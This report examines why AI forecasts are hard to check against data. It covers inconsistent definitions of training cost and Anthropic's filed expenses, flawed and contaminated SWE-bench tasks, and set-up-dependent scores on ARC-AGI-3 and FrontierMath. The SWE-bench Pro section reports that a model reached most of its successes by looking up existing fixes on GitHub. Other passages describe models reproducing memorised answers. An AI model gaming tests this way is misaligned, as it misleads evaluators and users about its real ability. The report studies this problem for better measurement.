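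The reported hours are believable, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people have doubted the numbers. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the counting formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the reported hours, that is 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. The chips were H800s, an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and this rate is about a third of the H100's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so it needed even less of the chip's capacity.

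*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate of 2.5 million chip-hours and $2.9 million. Its chip-hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure, but the two cost figures differ almost twofold, mainly because the paper assumed a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour.

The cost of the omitted work is harder to estimate. If the ratios that Cottier and colleagues found for AI models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also hold for DeepSeek, including experiments brings the compute cost to between $7 million and $22 million, and adding staff brings the total to between $9 million and $44 million. These ranges are rough, because DeepSeek may well have paid its staff less or experimented more. Buying the cluster at the $32,000 per chip implied by the GPT-4 figures would have cost about $65 million.

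Reviews of the field often compare cost figures without giving their definitions. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 with $50–100 million for GPT-4, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with about $100 million for GPT-4o, a later model. The general conclusion that DeepSeek-V3 cost much less to train than GPT-4 still holds, but the size of the gap depends on the definitions. GPT-4 was 14 times as expensive when both figures are rental values for the final run. Mixing definitions gives ratios from 7, using the amortised $40 million for GPT-4, to 18, using Altman's lower bound.

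A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the cost of DeepSeek-V3 as $5.576 million and that of MiniMax-M1, another Chinese AI model, as $0.53 million. The MiniMax-M1 figure is labeled as covering only three weeks of reinforcement learning. It excludes the earlier further pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens. Anyone who copied these costs into a dataset without the labels would record an unsupported tenfold difference.

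Reporting chip-hours instead of dollars avoids having to choose a price. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours with 30.84 million for Llama 3.1-405B. But chips differ in how much computation they can do in an hour, and chip-hours for the final run leave out the same experiments as a dollar figure for that run.

### What Anthropic spends on compute

Company accounts give a broader figure, a developer's total spending on compute. Until recently, outsiders had only press reports of this figure for Anthropic. The company then prepared to sell shares to the public, which required it to file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and later amendments.

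Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, gives the third-quarter figure as $9.863 billion. It puts spending in the first nine months of 2026 at $18.808 billion, 4.3 times the $4.381 billion for the same months of 2025.

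These sums include serving customers as well as research and training, and they are far larger than the cost of a single training run. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, as costing a few tens of millions of dollars. An estimate discussed below puts the company's spending on compute for training and research that year at about $4.1 billion.

If a forecaster applied the 2.4-fold annual growth in the cost of training runs to Anthropic's total spending, starting from $433 million in 2023, the forecast for the third quarter of 2026 would be about $6.6 billion a year. The recorded value is six times as high. This gap is not evidence against the 2.4-fold growth rate, because that rate doesn't describe company spending.

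Spending is also an imperfect measure of the amount of compute bought. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter and said that such compute currently costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic did not state the premium. If the premium were 50%, the $5.0 billion would have bought what $3.3 billion buys under a long contract, and total compute spending at long-contract prices would have been $8.2 billion. Growth from the second quarter's $5.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) would then be 46% instead of 76%, assuming that the second quarter included no short-term compute.

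The figure in Forlini's title is of yet another kind, a sum of contracts for future years that the October filing listed separately. According to Rijo, that filing left the overall total of purchase commitments and leases blank, and the November amendment gave it as $895.4 billion. That total can't be used to check a prediction of annual spending because, as Sacra notes, some of the payments run until 2045 and only $69.8 billion falls due within a year of September 2026.

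The evidence for OpenAI is thinner than for Anthropic, whose figures are expenses already incurred. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount.

### Anthropic's 2025 expenses, before and after the prospectus

Anthropic's filing can also be used to check an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which relied on a report in The Information, a technology news site, about the company's projections as of December 2025. Anthropic projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The report put training compute at $4.1 billion, and Epoch AI inferred from a gross margin of 40% that serving customers took another $2.7 billion. Because the year was nearly over, Epoch AI expected the final figures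 to be close to these, though it called its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

Anthropic's final cost figures came out in September 2026, when its IPO prospectus leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, which implies expenses of about $12.6 billion.

| Anthropic in 2025, billions of dollars | Estimate from press reports | Prospectus |
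|---|---|---|
| Compute (in the prospectus, with infrastructure) | 6.8 | 7.33 |
| All other expenses | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Total expenses | 9.7 | 12.6 |
| Compute as a share of the total | 70% | 58% |

The later compute figure is only 8% higher than the estimate, and the word "infrastructure" may account for some of the difference. The figure for total expenses rose by 30%. Part of this increase is probably also due to a change of definition, since an operating loss includes depreciation and the earlier measure of loss does not. Companies often exclude stock-based pay from measures like the earlier one as well.

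An unnoticed change in a cost figure affects a backtest in much the same way whatever its cause. A forecast of $12 billion for Anthropic's 2025 expenses would have looked 24% too high at the start of 2026 and 5% too low by the autumn. A forecasting model that used the early compute share to estimate how much of a developer's budget goes to chips would also have started from a figure 12 percentage points too high.

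The newer figures may change again. The third-quarter results are unaudited, and according to the cover of the original filing, its information is incomplete and may change. Anthropic had filed *Amendment No. 3* by 17 November, so a dataset that lists its source only as "Anthropic S-1" does not identify which version of the filing its figures came from.

### False growth and false decline

Switching definitions within a series distorts growth in the same way as the drifting compute estimates described earlier. Over *n* years, the recorded yearly growth is off by a factor equal to the *n*th root of the ratio between the costs under the two definitions. The table assumes true growth of 2.4-fold a year. The first number in each cell is the recorded growth after a switch from the amortised cost of the final run to the broader definition, and the second is for the opposite switch.

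| Other definition | Over 2 years | Over 4 years | Over 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental price (2 times as high) | 3.4x / 1.7x | 2.9x / 2.0x | 2.6x / 2.2x |
| Whole development with staff (about 4 times) | 4.8x / 1.2x | 3.4x / 1.7x | 2.9x / 2.0x |
| Hardware purchase (20 times) | 10.7x / 0.5x | 5.1x / 1.1x | 3.5x / 1.7x |

These figures compare only the first and last points. If the switch comes halfway through and the forecaster fits a line through evenly spaced points, the distortion is larger, because the exponent on that ratio is 1.5/n instead of 1/n.

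GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, released nine months apart in 2023, show how easily mixing definitions of cost can distort a trend. The AI Index gave rental values of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, while Cottier and colleagues gave amortised costs of $40 million and $30 million. Someone who took the GPT-4 figure from Cottier and colleagues and the Gemini Ultra figure from the AI Index would conclude that the cost of a leading AI model had risen almost fivefold in nine months. Swapping the sources gives a fall of more than 60%.

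Different AI costs can move in opposite directions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research on the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance, which has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. Training the leading AI model can become more expensive even as that cost falls, so nobody can grade a forecast that "AI costs will fall" without a definition of cost.

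### Does a consistent definition solve the problem?

If two definitions of cost differ only by a constant factor, they give the same growth rate, so the choice between them doesn't matter to a forecaster interested only in trends. The long-run data largely support this. Cottier and colleagues found that amortised costs grew 2.4-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) and costs based on rental prices grew 2.5-fold (2.1 to 3.1), with no statistically significant difference. The staff share of development costs also hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284.

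But the factor has to stay constant, and it doesn't always. From GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra, cost more than doubles under one definition and falls by a quarter under the other, even though each is applied consistently. Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs, chips it designs itself, gets at production cost and rents to others at a profit. Google does not sell TPUs, so the researchers had to guess their cost. For one generation, the estimates ran from $2,203 a chip, for manufacturing alone, to $12,119, the price of a comparable Nvidia chip, and the researchers took a value in between. When they left out AI models whose cost depended on such guesses, growth in amortised cost rose from 2.4-fold to about 3-fold a year, a statistically significant difference.

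The factor may have shifted much further since 2023. Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year, yet most of its 2026 AI models used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, below Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A data series on final training runs might show Anthropic's costs as flat while a series on company spending shows them growing faster than ever, and the two would be consistent. A forecaster who wants to know how much money is going into AI progress needs something closer to company spending, minus the cost of serving customers. Outsiders have had to infer that split from press reports.

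The level of a cost estimate also matters when a forecasting model compares it with what developers can afford. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. A training run with an amortised cost of $1 billion would take up 6% of that. Buying the hardware for the run would cost $20 billion, more than the quarter's revenue, if the ratio of purchase cost to amortised cost were twenty to one, as it was for GPT-4. If the forecasting model assumes that training runs stop growing when their cost reaches some share of revenue, the choice between amortised cost and purchase cost moves the stopping date by more than three years at the historical rate of cost growth, even if revenue stays the same.

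## SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, became a standard measure of how well AI models write software. OpenAI, which had created this version of SWE-bench, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Benchmark scores like these seem more reliable than estimates of compute or cost, because developers publish them, every model faces the same tasks, and a computer marks the answers.

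Each task is based on a fault that someone reported and a programmer fixed in one of twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The AI model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests that will check it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. Others already pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which guards against breaking something else. The model solves the task only if its code passes all the tests.

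The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had 2,294 tasks, many with vague issue reports or unfair tests. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the 500 tasks in under an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

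Forecasters liked the benchmark because its tasks were real work and because developers reported a score with almost every major release, which gave forecasters a long series to extrapolate. Pimpale and colleagues used it for their January 2026 forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 forecasters that included it as one of five benchmarks.

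### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the AI models or the tasks were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. The auditors ran o3, one of OpenAI's older AI models, 64 times and selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

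They found material flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks.

| Kind of flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details that the report does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for extra functions that the report does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original programmer wrote as part of the fix. The task description doesn't mention this function, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails the tests. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has wide tests. The original fix repaired three faults, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one.

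The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, since the auditors picked hard tasks. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, so their tests must accept at least some solutions.

Tests can also accept fixes that a project's maintainers would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the twelve projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many of them. A high score can therefore overstate how useful an AI model's code is, even on tasks without the flaws that OpenAI found.

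### Answers in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in an AI model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because the reports, the fixes and the discussion of them have been public for years. OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and a correct guess that Django had added it around version 4.1.

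OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the correct fix for each task and 15 turns to draw out details that it had not supplied. One AI judge rated how much each answer revealed, and a second checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some of the tasks. Gemini produced one fix when given only the task's identification number.

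OpenAI did not publish a count of affected tasks, so its probe does not show how many points contamination adds. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering and rewriting code, and rewording the reports, without changing what the programs do. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four AI models. The model that lost 14.4 points was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, and the other three lost at most 11.2 points. In separate tests, renaming lowered scores more than any other change.

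The disguise might make the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks that were newer than one of the AI models, GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's score stayed at 17.27%. This suggests that the disguise doesn't add difficulty, but the evidence is weak. The model solved only 19 tasks, so a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks. The drop on SWE-bench Verified also doesn't separate the effect of leaked answers from that of general familiarity with a famous project, which would help a human programmer too.

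### A ceiling of 83.6%, and scores above it

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. An AI model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would therefore score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's document about the model. It therefore passed about 470 tasks, including at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. Contamination is one possible reason, since a model trained on the original pylint fix could reproduce the required function name. Mythos Preview may also have inferred some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code.

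There may be fewer impossible tasks than OpenAI's count suggests. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark was flawed, which would put the ceiling at 90 to 95%. They started from 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were invalid, that would be about 48 tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark. The two estimates differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers found fault with a larger share of the hard tasks. OpenAI describes its flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so the 83.6% ceiling implied by its count is not a strict limit.

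Anthropic used an AI auditor to check Mythos Preview's solutions for contamination. As *SWE-bench*, another page of the same summary, explains, the auditor estimated the probability that each solution came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 80.8%, no matter how strictly Anthropic filtered out the suspect tasks. Most of the gain is therefore probably real, though the auditor can miss a memorized fix that the model has reworded.

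Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two effects usually don't cancel out. The next table shows why. It assumes that 16.4% of tasks are faulty and that these tasks would be as hard as the rest if their tests were fair.

| Tasks the AI model could solve on merit | Recorded score, no contamination | Remembers half of the faulty tasks | Also remembers a fifth of the sound tasks it would otherwise fail |
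|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 58.4% |
| 70% | 58.5% | 66.7% | 71.7% |
| 90% | 75.2% | 83.4% | 85.1% |

The errors cancel exactly in only one cell. A strong AI model loses more points to faulty tests than a weak one, because the weak one would have failed many of those tasks anyway. Memorizing sound tasks helps the weak model more, because it has more failures to turn into passes. Measured growth can therefore be too low or too high. A true rise of 40 points, from 50% to 90%, appears as 33 points if neither model is contaminated, 27 if both are contaminated as in the last column, and 43 if only the later one is.

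Every AI model is scored with the same faulty tests, so all models share that source of error. Contamination can differ between models because it depends on what each developer put into its training data and when, which outsiders cannot inspect.

### AI 2027's forecast of 85%

A footnote in *AI 2027*, quoted in *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. A co-author of the scenario, commenting on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), said "mid-2025" meant the end of August. The forecast was compared with Claude Opus 4.1's score of 74.5%. The AI Futures Project gave 72% as the starting point, so the score rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or about a fifth as much.

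If faulty tests put the ceiling at 83.6%, an AI model could reach 85% only with memorized answers or luck, but the ceiling explains only 1.4 points of the miss. The other 9.1 points correspond to at least 45 sound tasks that Opus 4.1 failed. If the ceiling was 90% or higher, as Brand and Denain estimated, it explains none of the miss.

The forecast was too high even after correcting for the faulty tests. Opus 4.1's 74.5% overall becomes 89% of the sound tasks, which is above the 85% forecast, but the same correction raises the starting point from 72% to 86% and the forecast to an impossible 102%. Progress is still a fifth of what the forecasters predicted. Correcting only the outcome would be unfair, because they extrapolated from scores that already included the faulty tests. Contamination doesn't explain the shortfall either, since Opus 4.1 would have scored lower without it.

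The choice of scores to compare matters more than the faulty tests. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives the same model, Opus 4.1, a score of 80% in August 2025 and calls the forecast "remarkably close". Scores around 80% then apparently came from set-ups that allowed several attempts at each task. If 80% is used as the outcome, progress was 8 of the predicted 13 percentage points, or 62%.

The starting score is just as uncertain. The 72% matches a score that OpenAI had reported for o3. Brand and Denain give 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released shortly before the scenario, and 70.2% with custom software around it. If progress is measured from 62.3% to 74.5%, it was 54% of what was predicted. The number of tasks also varied. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks instead of 500. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on those tasks, but its score on the full set could have been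 anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on how it did on the 23 missing tasks.

Even the reading most generous to the forecast, with a score of 80% and a ceiling of 83.6%, leaves a gap of 3.6 points that neither choice explains. The later record also suggests that progress really was slower than forecast. The best score was still 80.9% in February 2026, and Mythos Preview's 93.9% came in April, so recorded scores passed 85% about half a year late. Without contamination, the delay might have been longer.

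The respondents to the 2025 survey made a similar error. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the recorded score was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubts that flawed tasks held scores down, partly because 87% of the tasks were solved by at least one AI model in Epoch AI's own runs. That is a fair objection to a hard cap near 80%, but it is weaker evidence of what any single AI model could score, because the 87% combines the successes of many models.

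The effect on the overall assessment of *AI 2027* is small. SWE-bench Verified was one of 15 quantitative predictions that the AI Futures Project graded, so moving its result from 19% to 54% of the predicted pace would raise a simple average of the 15 by about two percentage points. The SWE-bench result is weak evidence about the scenario's overall pace, whichever figures a grader chooses.

### SWE-bench Pro, the recommended successor

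In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from more varied projects. OpenAI's probe had found less contamination there, and no AI model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the next day, audited 100 random tasks. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the required function. In one task from the Flipt software project, the original programmers had written an "is not one of" check that worked like "is one of". The benchmark's tests preserve the mistake, so a correct solution fails.

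In May 2026 the data company Datacurve reported that, in its own audit, SWE-bench Pro's automatic graders produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that roughly a third of the trials Datacurve reviewed had wrong verdicts. The two rates add up to a third only if both are shares of all trials, in which case the recorded pass rate in the sample was about 17 points too low. Datacurve had an interest in finding faults because it was introducing a rival benchmark, DeepSWE.

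OpenAI, which did not have that interest, reached a similar verdict in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its own recommendation.

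The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This score again doesn't fit a simple calculation of the highest possible score. Some broken tasks are too easy to pass rather than too hard. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark mainly in that group, and the agents put 4.1% there. If all the other broken tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75.3% by the engineers' count and 76.7% by the agents'. The top score is above both, so the leading AI model must have passed at least 26 tasks that a solver without luck or inside knowledge should have failed.

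Some AI models found answers during the test. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) describes an audit by Naman Jain, who works at the software company Cursor. In 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved an existing fix from public GitHub history. When Jain deleted the project histories and cut off the internet, the model's score fell by 14 points. If its original score was high, 63% of its successes would amount to far more than 14 points, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking them up. Someone who saw only the score could not have told which tasks the model had solved and which fixes it had looked up.

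Epoch AI blocks this route in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by removing internet access and all project history from after the original report. It also upgraded its testing software in February 2026, which raised scores significantly. Epoch AI re-tested the most important AI models and now shows only the new results by default. A forecaster who combined old and new scores would mistake the effect of the upgrade for AI progress.

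Stewart reports that in October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a programme that audits benchmarks and publishes verdicts on their quality. It labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Such an audit is most useful to a forecaster if it lists the faulty tasks, because anyone with the task-by-task results can then exclude them and recalculate both the forecast's starting point and its outcome.

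### Ranking AI models with a flawed benchmark

The benchmark is still useful for deciding which of two AI models is better. If every model fails the same 82 tasks, all scores shrink in the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. Large differences also hold up fairly well despite contamination. In Chen and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-v4-Flash led GPT-5.4-mini by 26 points on the original tasks and by 31 on the disguised ones. Mythos Preview also kept its lead over Opus 4.6 after Anthropic's filtering.

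Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. GPT-5.4-mini led GPT 5.1 by 2.2 points on the original tasks and trailed it by 0.6 on the disguised ones. Chance could explain a change that small, since the standard error of a score near 45% on 500 tasks is about 2.2 points. Contamination also biases scores in favour of developers who are less careful about keeping test answers out of their training data, and adding more tasks from the same projects would not remove that bias.

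Someone choosing a programming assistant only needs to know how the models rank, but forecasters usually also need the size of the gap between them, which depends on the benchmark's ceiling, or highest achievable score. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a commenter converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons. Under this conversion, the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the 50% horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because, without knowing the ceiling, "the derived time horizons could really be anything".

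The estimated improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview depends on the assumed ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the odds of solving a task rose from about 4:1 to 15:1, a factor of 3.7. With a ceiling of 95%, the odds on the solvable tasks rose from about 6:1 to 85:1, a factor of 15. With OpenAI's ceiling of 83.6%, the improvement can't be calculated because Mythos Preview's score is above the ceiling.

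## One AI model, several scores: test setups on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

An AI model can get different scores on the same benchmark, even when the tasks are sound and no answers have leaked. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, with one test set-up and 70.3% with another. The games and the AI model were the same, but the set-ups differed in *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that testers use to draw out an AI model's ability. The software, often called a scaffold or harness, passes information between the AI model and the task, runs the model's tools and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

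The test setup matters little on some benchmarks. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. The setup matters more when a task takes many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the agent software changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

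The token limit and the number of attempts also affect a model's score. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 25% of a set of hard mathematics problems with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, and 29% with ten times as many. It had exceeded the lower limit on only 3% of problems, so part of the four-point gain was probably chance. The score was 35% when a problem counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, and 46% when any of 32 attempts was enough.

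A better set-up can also raise the recorded ability of an old AI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents, a team that builds open-source agent software, later ran the same AI model with its own set-up and reported 99.95%. The two runs may have used different sets of games, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Leaving aside luck and contamination, a recorded score is a lower limit on what the AI model could have done, because poor elicitation can only hide ability.

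### ARC-AGI-3 with and without a memory

The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). An AI model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median for people who completed the same level. Humans can solve every game. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder.

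The standard set-up gives all AI models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this hurt GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier AI model. After each move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to interpret the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves.

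OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the AI model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the AI model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now calls a set-up with such features a Provider Adapter and reports its results alongside the standard ones. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compares the two set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The table gives four of these levels, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

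| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard set-up | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort, and at a slightly lower cost. In the standard column, it scored almost 18 points higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Chance may explain part of that gap, because ARC Prize scores a single run. Its testing policy caps spending at $10,000 a run, well below every cost in the table. A forecast that relied on the written cap would have excluded all of these results.

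The 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra is from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by release date. The 70.3% is from ARC Prize as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anyone who copies the ARC-AGI-3 column of *Results* into a dataset will mix the two set-ups, because the column lists a standard score for GPT-5.6 (7.78%, July) and an adapter score for GPT-6 (99.95%, September). On the standard set-up, the rise over those eight weeks was 55 points, which is still very large, but the column shows a rise of 92. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the mixed comparison.

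### Which number settles the forecast?

Suppose someone had predicted in spring 2026 that the best OpenAI model would score 75% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of November. Depending on the test set-up, the model's actual score is 70.3% or 100%, so the forecast is either about five points too high or 25 points too low.

If that forecaster extrapolated the official scores, 70.3% is the better outcome to use. According to The Decoder, the official leaderboard at the time tested every AI model with the same prompt and no custom software, so the forecast was about the next score under that setup. If the forecaster instead predicted when AI would be able to master unfamiliar games, 100% is the outcome to use, because an AI system did master them.

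ARC Prize had good reason to exclude custom software at first. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made set-up and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the set-up had in effect supplied the strategy. That objection is weaker for the Provider Adapter, which contains no instructions for particular games and has general memory features that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. But ARC Prize thinks a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to cope with the standard set-up too.

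The standard score is also useful to forecasters because it can still rise. It rose from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the adapter score went from 99.95% to 100%. A backtest using adapter scores for that period would show almost no progress.

### o3 on FrontierMath: 25% and 10%

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. OpenAI funded its development. When OpenAI demonstrated its AI model o3 in December 2024, it announced a score of just over 25%, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were scoring less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April and got about 10%, Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

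The two tests used different AI models, which explains part of the gap separately from elicitation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, with less computing power available during tests. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology.

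The test conditions also differed. Epoch AI had seen a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini. In a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, it suggested that OpenAI might have used better agent software or more computing power, or that the problem sets differed. The problem set for o3 had also changed between December and April.

Results on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC Prize benchmark, support the explanation that the AI model and its budget changed. ARC Prize ran both versions itself. The preview scored 76% within the normal spending limit and 88% with 172 times the computing power, while the released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which probably helped it. These results don't show how much each cause contributed to the FrontierMath gap, and nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the preview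 to find out.

A forecaster who joins the two series could underestimate progress. The best single run that Epoch AI had seen by October 2025 scored 29%. Compared with OpenAI's 25%, that was a gain of four points in ten months, which would have made AI mathematics look nearly stagnant. But Epoch AI's own tests in April 2025 had put the best AI model, o4-mini, at 15 to 19%, so scores in that series rose at least ten points in six months.

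Developers' figures can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then stood at 83% the next day. The Next Web identifies this as the model's FrontierMath score. As with Anthropic's share filing, a dataset has to record which version of a source each figure came from.

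### A forecast of 32% and a score of 94%

Some forecasts missed by too much for differences in test setup to matter. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) graded 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025, as part of a forecasting panel, he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The recorded score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had expected 97% only in 2030, and was still more optimistic than most of the panel.

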